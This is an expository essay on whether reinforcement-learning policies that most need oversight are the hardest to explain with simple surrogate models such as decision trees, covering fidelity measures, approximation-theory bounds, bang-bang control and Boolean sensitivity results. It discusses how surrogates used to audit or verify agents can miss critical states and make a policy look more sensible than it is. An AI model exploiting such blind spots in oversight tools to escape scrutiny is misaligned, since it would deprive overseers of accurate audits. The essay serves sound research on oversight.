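# Are the agent policies that most need oversight the hardest to explain with simple surrogate models?

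## Policies, surrogates and the conjecture

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains agents by rewarding them for what they do. An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to an action. Most policies of practical interest are neural networks, which contain thousands or billions of numbers and no stated reasons. A surrogate is a simpler model, such as a short decision tree, that researchers fit to imitate a policy in a form people can read.

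Simple surrogate models appeal to people who supervise agents, but they can imitate only some policies. The conjecture examined here is that the policies they cannot imitate are the dangerous ones. On this view, policies whose actions change sharply under small changes of input are both hard to imitate with a simple model and most in need of oversight, so surrogates succeed mainly where risk is lowest.

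### A cart, a pole and a tree with three splits

In the field's standard small example, an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole that is freely hinged to it. The *Cart Pole* page of Gymnasium, a software library of test environments, defines a version in which the agent observes four numbers at each step: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent earns one point per step. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees from vertical, the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed.

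A policy for this task is any function from those four numbers to "left" or "right". Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, give one that fits on a few lines. It is a decision tree with three splits, each of which compares an observed number with a threshold, and four leaves, each of which names an action:

- If the pole is turning left:
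  - and leans left, push left;
  - and leans right, push right.
- If the pole is turning right:
  - and leans left, push left;
  - and leans right, push right.

The two halves are almost equal, so the tree nearly reduces to pushing the cart in the direction the pole leans, which brings the cart back under the pole.

Vos and Verwer trained this tree directly on the task, with no network to imitate, so strictly speaking it is not a surrogate. A surrogate tree can look the same but is made by distillation, which means training a simpler model on the outputs of a more complex one. Someone trains a network, runs it, records its observations and actions, and then fits a tree to predict the actions. In a typical example from *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a cart-pole network with 38,531 trainable parameters played 750 episodes, and the record served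 as training data for trees of depth two to nine. Distillation requires only a tiny change in code. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for reasoning about explanations, calls the ordinary tree-fitting routine with the network's predicted labels in place of the true ones. The algorithm in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* by Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) goes beyond recorded inputs. It generates new ones for each branch as the tree grows and runs the original model on them to get its outputs.

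### Global and local surrogates

A tree that approximates the whole policy is a global surrogate. A local surrogate approximates the policy only near one input. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, distinguish local and global explanations by their purpose. A local explanation accounts for a particular action in a particular state, while a global one summarises the entire policy, for instance as a set of rules.

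Local surrogates match a policy more closely but cover less of the input space. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) treats this as a three-way trade-off between fidelity, complexity and coverage. As Bastani and colleagues note, someone must then check the explanations one decision at a time.

For agents, it is also unclear what should count as the neighbourhood. In *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2021) object to the common practice of making small random changes to the current input, because much of the explanation then covers states the agent will never reach. They instead simulate the policy forward from the current state and build a tree whose branches are the courses of action the agent may take next.

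Local surrogates alone do not refute the conjecture. If a policy's action flips every short distance, any simple rule holds only in a small region, and an overseer needs many such rules to understand more than one moment.

### Fidelity, on average and at worst

Fidelity is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which surrogate and policy choose the same action. For a policy π, a surrogate g and a distribution D of states s:

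F(g, π; D) = probability, for s drawn from D, that g(s) = π(s)

*ReShap* (2026) fits decision trees and regression models to agents that play video games such as Ms. Pac-Man. It reports fidelity as how often the surrogate chooses the same action as the trained policy. Some authors instead measure the gap between predicted probabilities, but the logic is the same.

A fidelity figure can't be interpreted without knowing the distribution of states it was measured on. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, lists three candidates: the states the original policy visits, the states the surrogate would visit if it were in control, and a hand-picked set of states relevant to a particular question. These differ because an agent's actions determine what it sees next. If the surrogate pushes the cart differently even once, the cart ends up in a different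 state, and the two policies can diverge further from there.

High average fidelity can also hide regions where a surrogate is poor. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, writes the overall disagreement as a weighted sum of the disagreements in separate regions, where each region's weight is its share of the distribution. Suppose a cart-pole surrogate agrees with its network on 99% of the states in which the pole is nearly upright, and on 40% of those in which it is close to falling. If the near-falls make up 5% of the distribution, overall fidelity is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.40, or about 96%, even though the surrogate does worse than a coin toss in the only states where the choice of action matters. States in which the wrong action does far more harm than in most others are called critical states, and average fidelity gives them no extra weight.

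Worst-case fidelity is a surrogate's lowest fidelity on any region in a stated list. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) applies the same idea to classifiers, comparing how well a surrogate matches the original model across subgroups. If each state is its own region, a single disagreement reduces worst-case fidelity to zero. Few surrogates could avoid this for a complex policy, so the result depends heavily on which regions are listed.

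Deproost and colleagues add that a policy's complexity is hard to estimate in advance, and that a policy may need only simple functions over large parts of its range and more complex ones elsewhere. The conjecture can therefore also be framed within a single policy, where a surrogate may fit the safe regions but fail to fit the dangerous ones.

### What overseers want from a surrogate

One use of a surrogate is to predict what an agent will do. Mern and colleagues have in mind systems in which a person approves an agent's actions before it takes them, such as a tool that recommends responses to a cyberattack. An analyst who can see the agent's likely next several actions can better judge whether to approve the first.

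Another is auditing, or looking for flaws that nobody thought to test. The correct push for a cart-pole agent should not depend on the cart's position on the track, and it should reverse if left and right are swapped. Bastani, Kim and Bastani saw from their extracted tree that the trained policy respected neither symmetry. They attributed this to the simulation, which always started from a similar position and in which the pole typically fell to the left at first. An overseer who knows this has reason to worry about how the agent will behave from other starting positions.

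The most demanding use is verification, which means proving that a property holds for every state in some set instead of checking a sample. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) chose decision trees for this reason in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, which introduced the VIPER algorithm for extracting them. A tree divides the state space into boxes with a simple rule in each, and existing solvers can handle that structure far more easily than a neural network. A proof about the tree applies to the network only where the two are known to agree.

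So the same surrogate may be good enough for one job and useless for another. High average fidelity over the states the agent visits is enough for routine prediction. An audit needs high fidelity in the region under suspicion, and carrying a proof over from the surrogate to the original policy needs something close to a worst-case guarantee of fidelity.

### Explaining an agent or replacing it

Researchers can use a tree fitted to a network either to understand the network, which still chooses the actions, or to replace it. Bewley argues that they often fail to distinguish these two uses and therefore measure the wrong thing.

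The argument goes back to Zhou's 2004 critique of work on extracting rules from neural networks. Zhou distinguishes fidelity, the surrogate's agreement with the network, from accuracy, the surrogate's agreement with the truth. When the network is wrong about an input, the surrogate can either copy the mistake, which raises fidelity and lowers accuracy, or correct it, which does the reverse. A surrogate can therefore be perfect on both measures only if the network makes no mistakes. This is the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. Zhou recommends choosing one aim and dropping the other, and Bewley agrees. For someone trying to understand a network that will stay in use, a surrogate that performs better than the network is a bad result, because it may conceal the network's limitations.

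The problem is worse for agents, because a single action in cart-pole has no label marking it as correct. The closest measure to accuracy is the total reward a policy collects. Two policies can collect the same reward while behaving very differently, so a tree that balances the pole as well as the network does may still be a poor account of how the network does it. Conversely, Eshbaugh (2025) argues in *Faithful to What?* that a surrogate for a network that predicts quantities can match it closely and still miss whatever made the network good at its task.

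Fidelity is the relevant measure for the conjecture. The dilemma also suggests how surrogates might mislead in the cases that most need oversight. If a network makes scattered, erratic errors, a small tree will tend to smooth them over, making the agent look more sensible than it is.

### What makes a policy brittle

Bastani and colleagues, in the verification paper, call a policy ε-robust at a state if it takes the same action at every state within a distance ε, where distance means the largest change in any one observed number. A brittle policy is roughly the opposite: its action often changes when its input changes slightly. The word "brittle" is of little use without specifying which changes are meant and how often the action flips. The flip rate, which is the probability that a small random change of input changes the chosen action, measures the average case, while ε-robustness concerns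 the worst case. A policy can have a low flip rate at a state and still not be ε-robust there, because the action may flip at one nearby point that an attacker would find by searching but small random changes would almost never hit.

A related quantity is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. A small constant means a smooth function. A choice between two actions can only jump from one to the other, so the constant applies instead to the scores that a network typically computes for each action before taking the highest. If the highest score leads by a margin m, and no score has a Lipschitz constant above L, then no input change smaller than m/(2L) can change the action.

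A brittle policy can have a simple surrogate, as cart-pole shows. A well-balanced pole spends most of its time near vertical, where the rule "push toward the side on which it leans" switches between left and right. Small changes in the angle therefore flip the action often, so the policy has a high flip rate on the states it visits, yet a tree with a single split reproduces it perfectly. By contrast, a tree with four leaves cannot reproduce a policy that alternates between left and right in bands of angle a thousandth of a radian wide, because the permitted range holds about four hundred such bands. The difficulty for a small tree comes from the number of separate places at which the action flips. It also depends on the kind of surrogate, since the banded policy has a short description in words.

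### The conjecture in three claims

Need for oversight has three parts: how likely an agent is to act harmfully, how bad the harm would be, and how little else would catch it. Much of this depends on where the agent works. A policy that balances a simulated pole needs almost no oversight however erratic it is, while the same erratic rule in a machine that works beside people needs a lot. Brittleness does not settle the matter, and the conjecture has to connect the two. It breaks into claims that evidence can test separately:

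1. Simple models cannot match brittle policies.
2. Brittle policies are the ones that most need oversight.
3. Good surrogates are therefore concentrated among low-risk policies.

Claim 1 is partly mathematical, since it depends on how large a tree must be to follow a given function, and partly experimental, since real policies may be easier or harder to follow than the theorems allow for. Claim 2 is empirical, and no theorem about trees bears on it. An obvious counterexample would be an agent that steadily pursues a harmful aim by a simple rule, which is dangerous without being brittle.

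Claim 3 describes a selection effect: policies that receive an acceptable surrogate are on average less risky than those that do not. If it is true, a long list of well-explained agents is little evidence about the agents that people have most reason to worry about. But it follows from the other two claims only if both hold. If surrogates often fail to match brittle policies, but those policies are no more dangerous than the rest, then the failures are not concentrated where the risk is. If brittle policies are dangerous but a modest tree can match them, then overseers have good surrogates for risky agents and the worry disappears. Claim 3 might still be true for a reason other than brittleness, for instance because hard tasks produce policies that are both complicated and risky.

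The conjecture also doesn't follow if both claims hold only as loose tendencies. Suppose that, across many policies, brittleness has a correlation of 0.6 with surrogate failure and of 0.6 with need for oversight. The correlation between surrogate failure and need for oversight could still be as low as −0.28, which would mean that surrogates tend to work slightly better on the policies that need more oversight. This third correlation is guaranteed to be positive only when the squares of the other two add up to more than one, as they do at 0.8 each.

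## Approximation theory: how many pieces a simple surrogate needs

Approximation theory studies how closely simple functions can approximate complicated ones, so it can partly answer whether simple models can match brittle policies. Many of its results are stated as numbers of pieces, where a piece is a region of the input space on which a policy follows one simple formula or takes one action. Each leaf of a decision tree covers one box-shaped piece, so the number of pieces is roughly the number of lines someone would have to read.

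### Covering a smooth function with a grid

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, and let f be the score of the first minus the score of the second. The policy takes the first action when f is positive and the second when f is negative. If a surrogate g stays within δ of f in every state, the surrogate and the policy can choose different actions only in states where the policy's two scores differ by at most δ.

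Now suppose that the policy observes d numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and that f has Lipschitz constant L. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, builds a surrogate for such a function from constants:

1. Cut each axis into m equal parts. This divides the input space into m^d cells with sides of length 1/m.
2. In each cell, replace f with its value at the centre of the cell.
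3. The points furthest from the centre are the corners, at a distance of √d/(2m). Since f changes by at most L per unit of distance, the error is at most L√d/(2m).
4. The error is therefore at most δ whenever m ≥ L√d/(2δ).

For δ = 0.1 the counts are as follows.

| Inputs (d) | Lipschitz constant (L) | Cells per side (m) | Cells in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 15 | 225 |
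| 2 | 20 | 142 | 20,164 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 160,000 |
| 4 | 20 | 200 | 1.6 billion |
| 10 | 2 | 32 | about 10^15 |

With two inputs, a function ten times as steep needs about ninety times as many cells. Going from two inputs to ten at the same L multiplies the count by about five trillion, so the number of inputs can matter more than steepness. At L = 2, the four observations in cart-pole lead to 160,000 cells, although a tree with three splits balances the pole.

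The same formula shows why local surrogates are easier to build. On a cube with sides of 0.1, a function of four inputs with L = 2 needs 16 cells instead of 160,000. But with ten inputs, even this small cube needs about a million cells.

### The worst function in the class

The grid bound gives a number of cells that is always enough, but a particular function may need far fewer. For example, the function f(x) = 2x₁, which doubles the first of ten inputs and ignores the rest, has a Lipschitz constant of 2. Ten slabs match it to within 0.1, while the grid would use 10^15 cells.

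Some functions need an enormous number of pieces. Consider a function with four inputs and L = 2, where each axis is divided into nine equal parts. Each cell contains a cone of slope 2, with its tip at the cell's centre and about 0.11 above or below zero. Neighbouring cones point in opposite directions, alternating like the colours on a chessboard. No constant lies within 0.1 of both an upward tip and a downward one, and any box that contains two tips also contains two neighbouring ones. Each leaf of a tree can therefore cover only one tip, so the tree needs at least 9⁴ = 6,561 leaves. With ten inputs, it needs at least 9^10, or about 3.5 billion. These figures are well below the grid's, but they also grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

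A chessboard is easy to describe in words, so a cleverer kind of surrogate might describe this particular example briefly, but no kind can do so for the whole class of such functions. If each of the 6,561 cones can point either way, there are 2^6561 different functions, and no surrogate is within 0.1 of more than one of them. Most of them therefore need a description of about 6,561 bits in any language.

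The general form of this argument uses metric entropy, whose classic treatment is Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov's *ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces* (1959). The metric entropy of a class of functions is the logarithm of the smallest number of functions needed to put every member of the class within δ of at least one of them. In base 2, it is measured in bits. Lanthaler's *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators* (2024) links entropy to model size. B bits can describe at most 2^B surrogates, so a family of surrogates that approximates every member of the class within δ needs at least as many bits as the class has entropy. For functions with Lipschitz constant at most L on a d-dimensional cube, that entropy grows like (L/δ)^d. Lanthaler's lower bound implies this rate, and *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound of the same order.

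So some functions with Lipschitz constant L need about that many bits, but not necessarily all of them. Lanthaler points out that a class with a single member has zero entropy, because a decoder can have that function built in. Lanthaler also shows that in infinite-dimensional settings, "generic" Lipschitz functions, meaning almost all of them in a topological sense, are individually very hard to approximate. But training doesn't pick policies at random from the set of all smooth functions, and the cart-pole policy is evidently not a generic one.

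Rao states the lower bound as if it held for every function with Lipschitz constant L. A constant function is a counterexample, since it satisfies the condition for any L and has a perfect surrogate one line long. The error comes late in the proof, which takes the most that f can vary across a region, L times the region's width, and treats it as the least that f must vary. The bound is also weak for the functions it does fit. Ignoring constants, it gives d·log₂(L/δ) bits, which is about 43 for ten inputs, L = 2 and δ = 0.1, while the cones show that some of these functions need billions.

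All of these counts concern the worst error over all inputs, whereas fidelity is an average, and averaging can change the count. *Entropy and Learning of Lipschitz Functions under Log-Concave Measures* (2025) uses low-degree polynomials to approximate Lipschitz functions of many inputs, measuring error as an average over a distribution such as the Gaussian. For a fixed average error, the number of terms grows as a power of the number of inputs instead of exponentially. This helps computation more than explanation, because a person can't understand a polynomial with millions of terms. But in the infinite-dimensional problems that Lanthaler studies, the required size still grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, even with averaging.

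### Counting the length of a program

The number of pieces is a crude measure of simplicity, because a rule with many pieces may still be short to write down. Rao instead uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces a function. Rao's "complexity gap" theorem shows that any surrogate significantly simpler than the original model by this measure differs from it on at least one input. This follows from the definition, because if the surrogate matched the model on every input, its program would also reproduce the model, and the model would be no more complex than the surrogate.

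The theorem rules out a perfect simplification, but it doesn't limit how good an imperfect one can be. For example, a policy might push the cart toward the side on which the pole leans, except in one state whose coordinates take a million random digits to write down. Its shortest program is very long, so every short surrogate makes a mistake somewhere, yet "push toward the lean" has a fidelity of practically 100%. The theorem also applies to both smooth and brittle policies, so it can't distinguish them. And it concerns the complexity of the function, not of the network that computes it. A network with 38,531 parameters may compute a function that a short program could compute exactly, and the theorem wouldn't rule out that simplification.

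Rao's result on random functions is more persuasive. Suppose a policy observes 20 yes-or-no facts, and its designer chose the action for each of the 1,048,576 combinations by tossing a coin. Any one surrogate has a tiny chance of agreeing with this policy on more than three quarters of the combinations, and there are too few short surrogates for any of them to be likely to do so. Rao concludes that every surrogate errs on at least a quarter of inputs unless it is almost as long as the full table of answers, but this is too strong. A surrogate that copies three quarters of the table, and answers the remaining quarter with whichever action is more common there, errs on at most an eighth of inputs. Rao's counting argument does work for surrogates of up to about 189,000 bits, which is about 18% of the table's length.

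Within that range the result fits the conjecture well. A random policy is very brittle, since changing one of the 20 facts flips the action half the time, and no readable surrogate approximates it well. The difficulty comes from the lack of any pattern in the flips, rather than from brittleness itself. Parity, the rule that acts on whether the number of yeses is odd, is even more brittle because changing any single fact flips the action. It can still be stated in one sentence, although it is a standard hard case for decision trees.

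### Abrupt policies with short descriptions

The grid guarantees a surrogate of manageable size when a function is smooth and has few inputs. A function that isn't smooth has no such guarantee, but it may still have a small surrogate. The classic example is a bang-bang controller, which uses only the two most extreme actions, such as full force left and full force right, so its output jumps and has no finite Lipschitz constant.

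Consider a mass of one unit on a frictionless track, with position x and velocity v. A motor can push it with any force between −1 and 1, and the aim is to bring it to rest at x = 0 as quickly as possible. The best plan is to accelerate toward the target at full force and then brake at full force. The only thing left to work out is when to switch. Under full braking, the mass stops after a distance of v²/2, so braking should begin when the remaining distance equals v²/2. Allowing for both directions of travel, these states form a single curve:

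x = −v|v|/2

The policy pushes left at full force when x + v|v|/2 is positive and right at full force when it is negative. A mass that starts at rest at x = 1 accelerates for one unit of time, reaches the curve x + v|v|/2 = 0 at x = ½, and brakes for one more unit.

This policy has two pieces and can be written in one line, but like the rule for balancing a nearly upright pole, it is brittle on the states it visits. While the mass brakes, it travels along the switching curve, so a small random error in its measured position or velocity flips the action about half the time.

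A tree that can split only on x and v has to approximate the curve with a staircase. It can divide the range of velocities into equal strips and use one position threshold in each. Because the curve slopes in only one direction, such a staircase with n leaves disagrees with the policy on at most 1/n of any rectangle of states. If every state in the rectangle is equally likely, twenty leaves are enough for 95% fidelity and a hundred for 99%. Fidelity can be lower on the states the mass visits, because the mass spends half its journey on the curve, and a staircase that runs through the middle of the curve puts about half of those states on the wrong side.

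A theorem about functions of one input supports the same conclusion. *Entropies of sets of functions of bounded variation* considers functions that can be much rougher than Lipschitz ones, in that a step of size r in the input may change the output by r^α, for some α below 1. When α is ½, for example, a step of 0.0001 can change the output by 0.01. The metric entropy of this class is of order (1/δ)^(1/α). Capping the total distance the output may travel up and down across the whole input range reduces the entropy to order (1/δ)·log(1/δ), whatever α is. With α = ½ and δ = 0.01, and ignoring constants, this is a reduction from ten thousand to a few hundred. Steepness therefore adds little to the entropy as long as the function does not keep going up and down.

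Bang-bang policies are also common among trained agents. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues explain why in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021), using a standard result from control theory. At each instant, the best action maximises a certain expression. If force is not penalised, that expression is linear in the action, so its maximum is at one end of the allowed range. A penalty proportional to the force adds a third option, doing nothing, and a penalty on the square of the force generally leads to intermediate actions.

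Seyde and colleagues then tested how much an agent loses if it can use only the maximum or minimum force at each joint. In the usual Gaussian policy, the network outputs an average force and a spread, and the agent samples its action from that distribution. In their bang-bang policy, the network instead outputs the probability of choosing the maximum force over the minimum. They compared the two using four learning algorithms on simulated bodies that included a cheetah, a dog and a humanoid. The bang-bang policies generally performed about as well as the Gaussian ones. They did worse when the task penalized force, as in balancing a pole that needs only gentle corrections, and in a few combinations of algorithm and task. The Gaussian policies often ended up using mostly the extremes even though they could use intermediate forces. When the researchers trained bang-bang policies to imitate trained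 Gaussian ones, the copies did well on every task except the humanoid.

The abrupt policies also coped about as well as the other kind with changes to mass, friction and body shape, and with sensor noise, delays and lost signals. Seyde and colleagues suggest that a heavy body smooths out the jumps because it cannot respond to each one instantly. They ran all these tests in simulation, and warn that constant switching can wear out real hardware.

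This doesn't prove that the trained policies have small surrogates. Seyde and colleagues didn't fit any trees, and a network that uses only extreme actions may still switch between them along a very complicated boundary. They note that in some control problems a bang-bang solution has to switch infinitely often in a finite time. The boundary for the moving mass is a single simple curve, but nobody has shown that a simulated humanoid has a similarly simple one.

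### A simple task whose best policy has exponentially many pieces

The best theoretical support for the conjecture comes from *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2020), which constructs a task with only one input and very simple rules, but an extremely complicated best policy.

The state s is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. Action 0 doubles s and drops any whole-number part, so 0.7 becomes 0.4. Action 1 does the same but also adds a tiny amount, 2^−H. The agent earns one point at each step in which s is at least ½, minus a small penalty whenever it takes action 1. Later rewards count for less, and H is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter.

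The task is easier to follow in binary. Doubling a number shifts its binary digits one place to the left, and s is at least ½ exactly when its first digit is 1. So each digit moves toward the front, and the agent earns a point whenever a 1 gets there. Action 1 adds one unit in place H. In effect, the agent can change only the digit about to enter place H, so it should make that digit a 1 if it isn't already.

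Suppose H = 4. The state 0.375 is 0.01100 in binary. Its fifth digit is 0, so the agent should take action 1, which leads to 0.1101. The nearby state 0.40625 is 0.01101. Its fifth digit is already 1, so the agent should take action 0, which also leads to 0.1101. The two states are only 1/32 apart but need different actions.

In general, the best policy takes action 1 exactly when digit H+1 is 0. It therefore alternates between the two actions in bands of width 2^−(H+1) and has 2^(H+1) pieces, which is 32 for H = 4, 2,048 for H = 10 and about two million for H = 20. A random change to the input that is large compared with the band width flips the action about half the time. A small tree takes a single action across each leaf, where the policy alternates between both, so the two agree on barely more than half of the states. For H = 10, a tree with 100 leaves has a fidelity of at most 52.4%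 when all states are equally likely, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Dong and colleagues prove that any policy earning at least 92% of the optimal reward has a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H. A simpler policy therefore can't make up for low fidelity by earning almost as much reward in some other way. A policy that takes the same action across two neighbouring bands is wrong in one of them. Unless it has a huge number of pieces, the states it visits also stay spread almost evenly over the whole range, so it can't avoid the states where it is wrong. The constants in the proof apply when the horizon H is above 500.

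However, the loss of reward is bounded. An agent that always takes action 0 finds a 1 at the front half the time. For large H, this one-piece policy earns about 73% of the optimal reward, and the exponentially many pieces add the remaining 27% or so.

To see how often simple tasks have best policies with many pieces when nobody designs them that way, Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 one-dimensional tasks at random, in which the effect of each action had at most four straight pieces. With a horizon of ten steps, 8.6% of these tasks had a best policy with more than 100 pieces. When the researchers biased the generator toward rules that fluctuate more, 68.7% had more than 1,000. The phenomenon can therefore occur without deliberate design, but most of the purely random tasks didn't show it. In one example, whose best policy had 765 pieces, a standard learning algorithm fell short of the optimal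 reward even with a network of 16,384 hidden units.

There is less evidence for realistic tasks. Dong and colleagues looked at simulated humanoids, a robot hand that turns a cube, and several other benchmarks, and found none whose best policy was too complex for a sufficiently large network. This is weak evidence about surrogates, because a large network can represent far more pieces than anyone could read. Counting the linear regions in trained agents is a more direct test.

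In this family of tasks, the best possible policy is brittle, so the brittleness comes from the task and better training wouldn't remove it. The example therefore supports the claim that simple models cannot match some brittle policies. It is not evidence about whether such policies are dangerous, because the worst this agent can do is miss some points.

### Difficulty depends on the surrogate's vocabulary

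The best policy in this task has 2^(H+1) pieces, but one short rule describes it: take action 1 if binary digit H+1 of s is 0. A tree that splits on the size of s needs a leaf for every band, while one that can split on the binary digits of s needs only one split. The policy can also be written as a very short program, which only has to store H and a few instructions. The moving mass is a milder case. A tree that compares x and v with thresholds needs a staircase of splits, while one that can use x + v|v|/2 needs a single split.

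So how hard a policy is to explain depends on which terms the surrogate is allowed to use. This weakens the conjecture in its general form, since a brittle policy may seem impossible to explain in one vocabulary and trivial in another. But the terms have to make sense to the reader independently of the policy. If a surrogate could split on "the action the network takes here", every policy would have a perfect tree with one split, and nobody would learn anything from it.

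A simple explanation also requires finding the right terms. The one-sentence description exists because Dong and colleagues designed the task and knew that binary digits were the right terms. A routine that fits trees to recorded states and actions would try thresholds on s, achieve about 50% fidelity, and give no hint that binary digits would work better. Someone could then wrongly conclude that the policy was inexplicable and have no way of discovering the mistake.

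Another way to describe the policy is by its goal. Dong and colleagues show that an agent can recover the best policy by planning, which means using the simple rules of the world to simulate the results of different actions. Looking k steps ahead cuts the number of pieces the agent has to store by a factor of about 2^k. An overseer could likewise explain the agent as taking whichever action leads to the most reward under these rules. This explanation is short and true, but it's a poor tool for predicting the next action because the overseer has to repeat the agent's planning, and a naive search has to consider 2^k sequences of actions.

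### Smooth models can be larger

Smoothness makes a function easier to tabulate, so it would be natural to expect smooth models to be small. For models that fit noisy data, Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove almost the reverse. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n data points, each with d inputs, more closely than the noise in the data would warrant. Then, with high probability and up to constants and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant is at least

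√(nd/p)

About n parameters are enough to fit n data points with d inputs each, but a smooth fit takes about nd. For example, a smooth fit to 100,000 data points with 100 inputs each needs roughly ten million parameters. A model with only 100,000 parameters must have a Lipschitz constant about ten times as large.

The proof uses the fact, related to isoperimetry, that a smooth function in high dimensions takes nearly the same value on almost all of the data. A particular function with Lipschitz constant L therefore has a chance of only about e^(−nd/L²) of matching n noisy labels. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p different functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to match the labels. Rearranging this gives the formula above.

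Bubeck and Sellke show that n(d+1) parameters are enough for a smooth model to meet this limit. Their construction places a smooth bump at every data point, with a height equal to that point's label. The resulting model has a small Lipschitz constant, but nobody would want to read it, because it stores a copy of the dataset without summarizing it.

The law assumes that the labels contain noise, the parameters are not astronomically large, and the inputs follow a suitably spread-out distribution. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the last condition and obtains a weaker bound of order √(n/p), which does not rule out a smooth fit with about n parameters on some data. For low dimensions, More and colleagues cite a different bound on the Lipschitz constant, of order n^(1/d), which doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Intuitively, n points in a confined space must have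 close neighbours, and noise gives some of those neighbours different labels, so any function that fits them all has to change quickly.

The law also concerns a function's steepest slope, which may occur at few inputs. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small. Such a model would have a large Lipschitz constant, but small random changes to its input would hardly ever change its output much.

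The law also constrains distillation. Bubeck and Sellke show that training a large smooth network and then distilling it into a small one improves the small network's trade-off between size and smoothness by at most a logarithmic factor in the large network's size. A small copy that fits the noisy data as closely as the original must therefore be rougher than the original. A readable surrogate usually avoids this by ignoring the noise, but if it is a tree, its output still jumps at every threshold. An overseer can't tell from the tree alone whether the policy's action also changes abruptly there or changes gradually.

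## Decision-tree theory: when frequent flips force disagreement

Approximation theory starts from how steep a function is. When a policy observes only yes-or-no features, such as "the door is open" or "the battery is low", we can more directly count how often changing a feature changes the action, then work out how large a decision tree must be to imitate the policy. Below, the policy chooses between two actions, and each split in a tree tests one feature. A tree's depth is the largest number of splits on any path from its top to a leaf.

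### Three measures of flipping

A policy's sensitivity at an input is the number of features that would each change the action if flipped alone. For example, the majority rule on three yes/no features acts when at least two are yes. At yes-yes-no, flipping either yes changes the action but flipping the no doesn't, so the sensitivity is 2. At yes-yes-yes, no single flip changes the action, so the sensitivity is 0.

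Total influence is the average sensitivity over all inputs. For majority on three features, six of the eight inputs have sensitivity 2 and the other two have sensitivity 0, so the total influence is 1.5. *Average sensitivity and noise sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions* (2009) equivalently defines total influence as the sum of the influences of all features, where a feature's influence is the probability that flipping it changes the action at a random input. Each feature in the majority example has an influence of ½.

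Noise sensitivity is the probability that the action changes when each feature of a random input flips independently with a small probability q. It is the flip rate for one kind of random change, in which several features can flip at once. With q = 10%, the majority rule changes its action 2.8% of the time at the two unanimous inputs and 17.2% of the time at the other six, so its noise sensitivity is the average, 13.6%.

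These measures can rank the same policies differently:

| Policy on three features | Greatest sensitivity | Total influence | Flip rate at q = 10% | Depth of exact tree | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first feature | 1 | 1 | 10% | 1 | 2 |
| Act if all three are yes | 3 | 0.75 | 6.8% | 3 | 4 |
| Act if at least two are yes (majority) | 2 | 1.5 | 13.6% | 3 | 6 |
| Act if an odd number are yes (parity) | 3 | 3 | 24.4% | 3 | 8 |

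The all-yes rule has the same maximum sensitivity as parity but the lowest flip rate of the four, because it is very sensitive at only one input.

### Matching a policy exactly

A tree that matches a policy on every input must be at least as deep as the policy's greatest sensitivity. If flipping feature 7 changes the policy's action at some input, but that input's path through the tree has no split on feature 7, the original and flipped inputs reach the same leaf. The tree then gives both the same action and is wrong about at least one of them. The path must therefore split on every feature whose flip changes the policy's action at that input.

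For nearly thirty years nobody knew whether the reverse also holds, or whether a policy with low sensitivity everywhere might still need an enormously deep tree. Huang (2019), in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*, settled the matter with a proof of under two pages. It concerns the degree of a policy. Any rule on yes-or-no features can be written as a polynomial in zeros and ones, and its degree is the largest number of features multiplied together in one term. "Act if all three are yes" is x₁x₂x₃, which has degree 3. Huang proved that the degree is at most the square of the greatest sensitivity, s. Earlier results imply that the depth of the best exact tree is at most the cube of the degree, so

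s ≤ depth ≤ s⁶

The sixth-power bound may be higher than necessary. In the most extreme examples listed in *Degree vs. Approximate Degree and Quantum Implications of Huang's Sensitivity Theorem* (Aaronson, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020), the depth grows roughly as s³.

Huang describes sensitivity as a discrete analogue of smoothness. Policies that are smooth in this sense are easy for decision trees in theory, but not necessarily in practice. A policy with a million features and a maximum sensitivity of 3 has an exact tree of depth at most 729, which is far less than a million, but a tree of that depth can still have up to 2^729 leaves.

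Exact explanations of single decisions can also be long. A certificate for an input is a set of its features whose values determine the action regardless of the other features, so it works as an exact local explanation. It must include every sensitive feature, but it may need many others. *Optimal Unambiguous DNFs and Alon-Saks-Seymour* (Pabbaraju, 2026) constructs policies for which some input needs a certificate whose size grows as the cube of the greatest sensitivity. The best known upper limit is about the fifth power.

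A single very sensitive input is enough to make an exact tree deep. Consider a policy that acts only if 30 features are all yes. Its sensitivity at the all-yes input is 30, so an exact tree needs a depth of 30. But a tree with no splits, which never acts, agrees with the policy on all but one of about a billion inputs. Even the exact tree is easy to read, because it is a single chain of 30 splits with 31 leaves.

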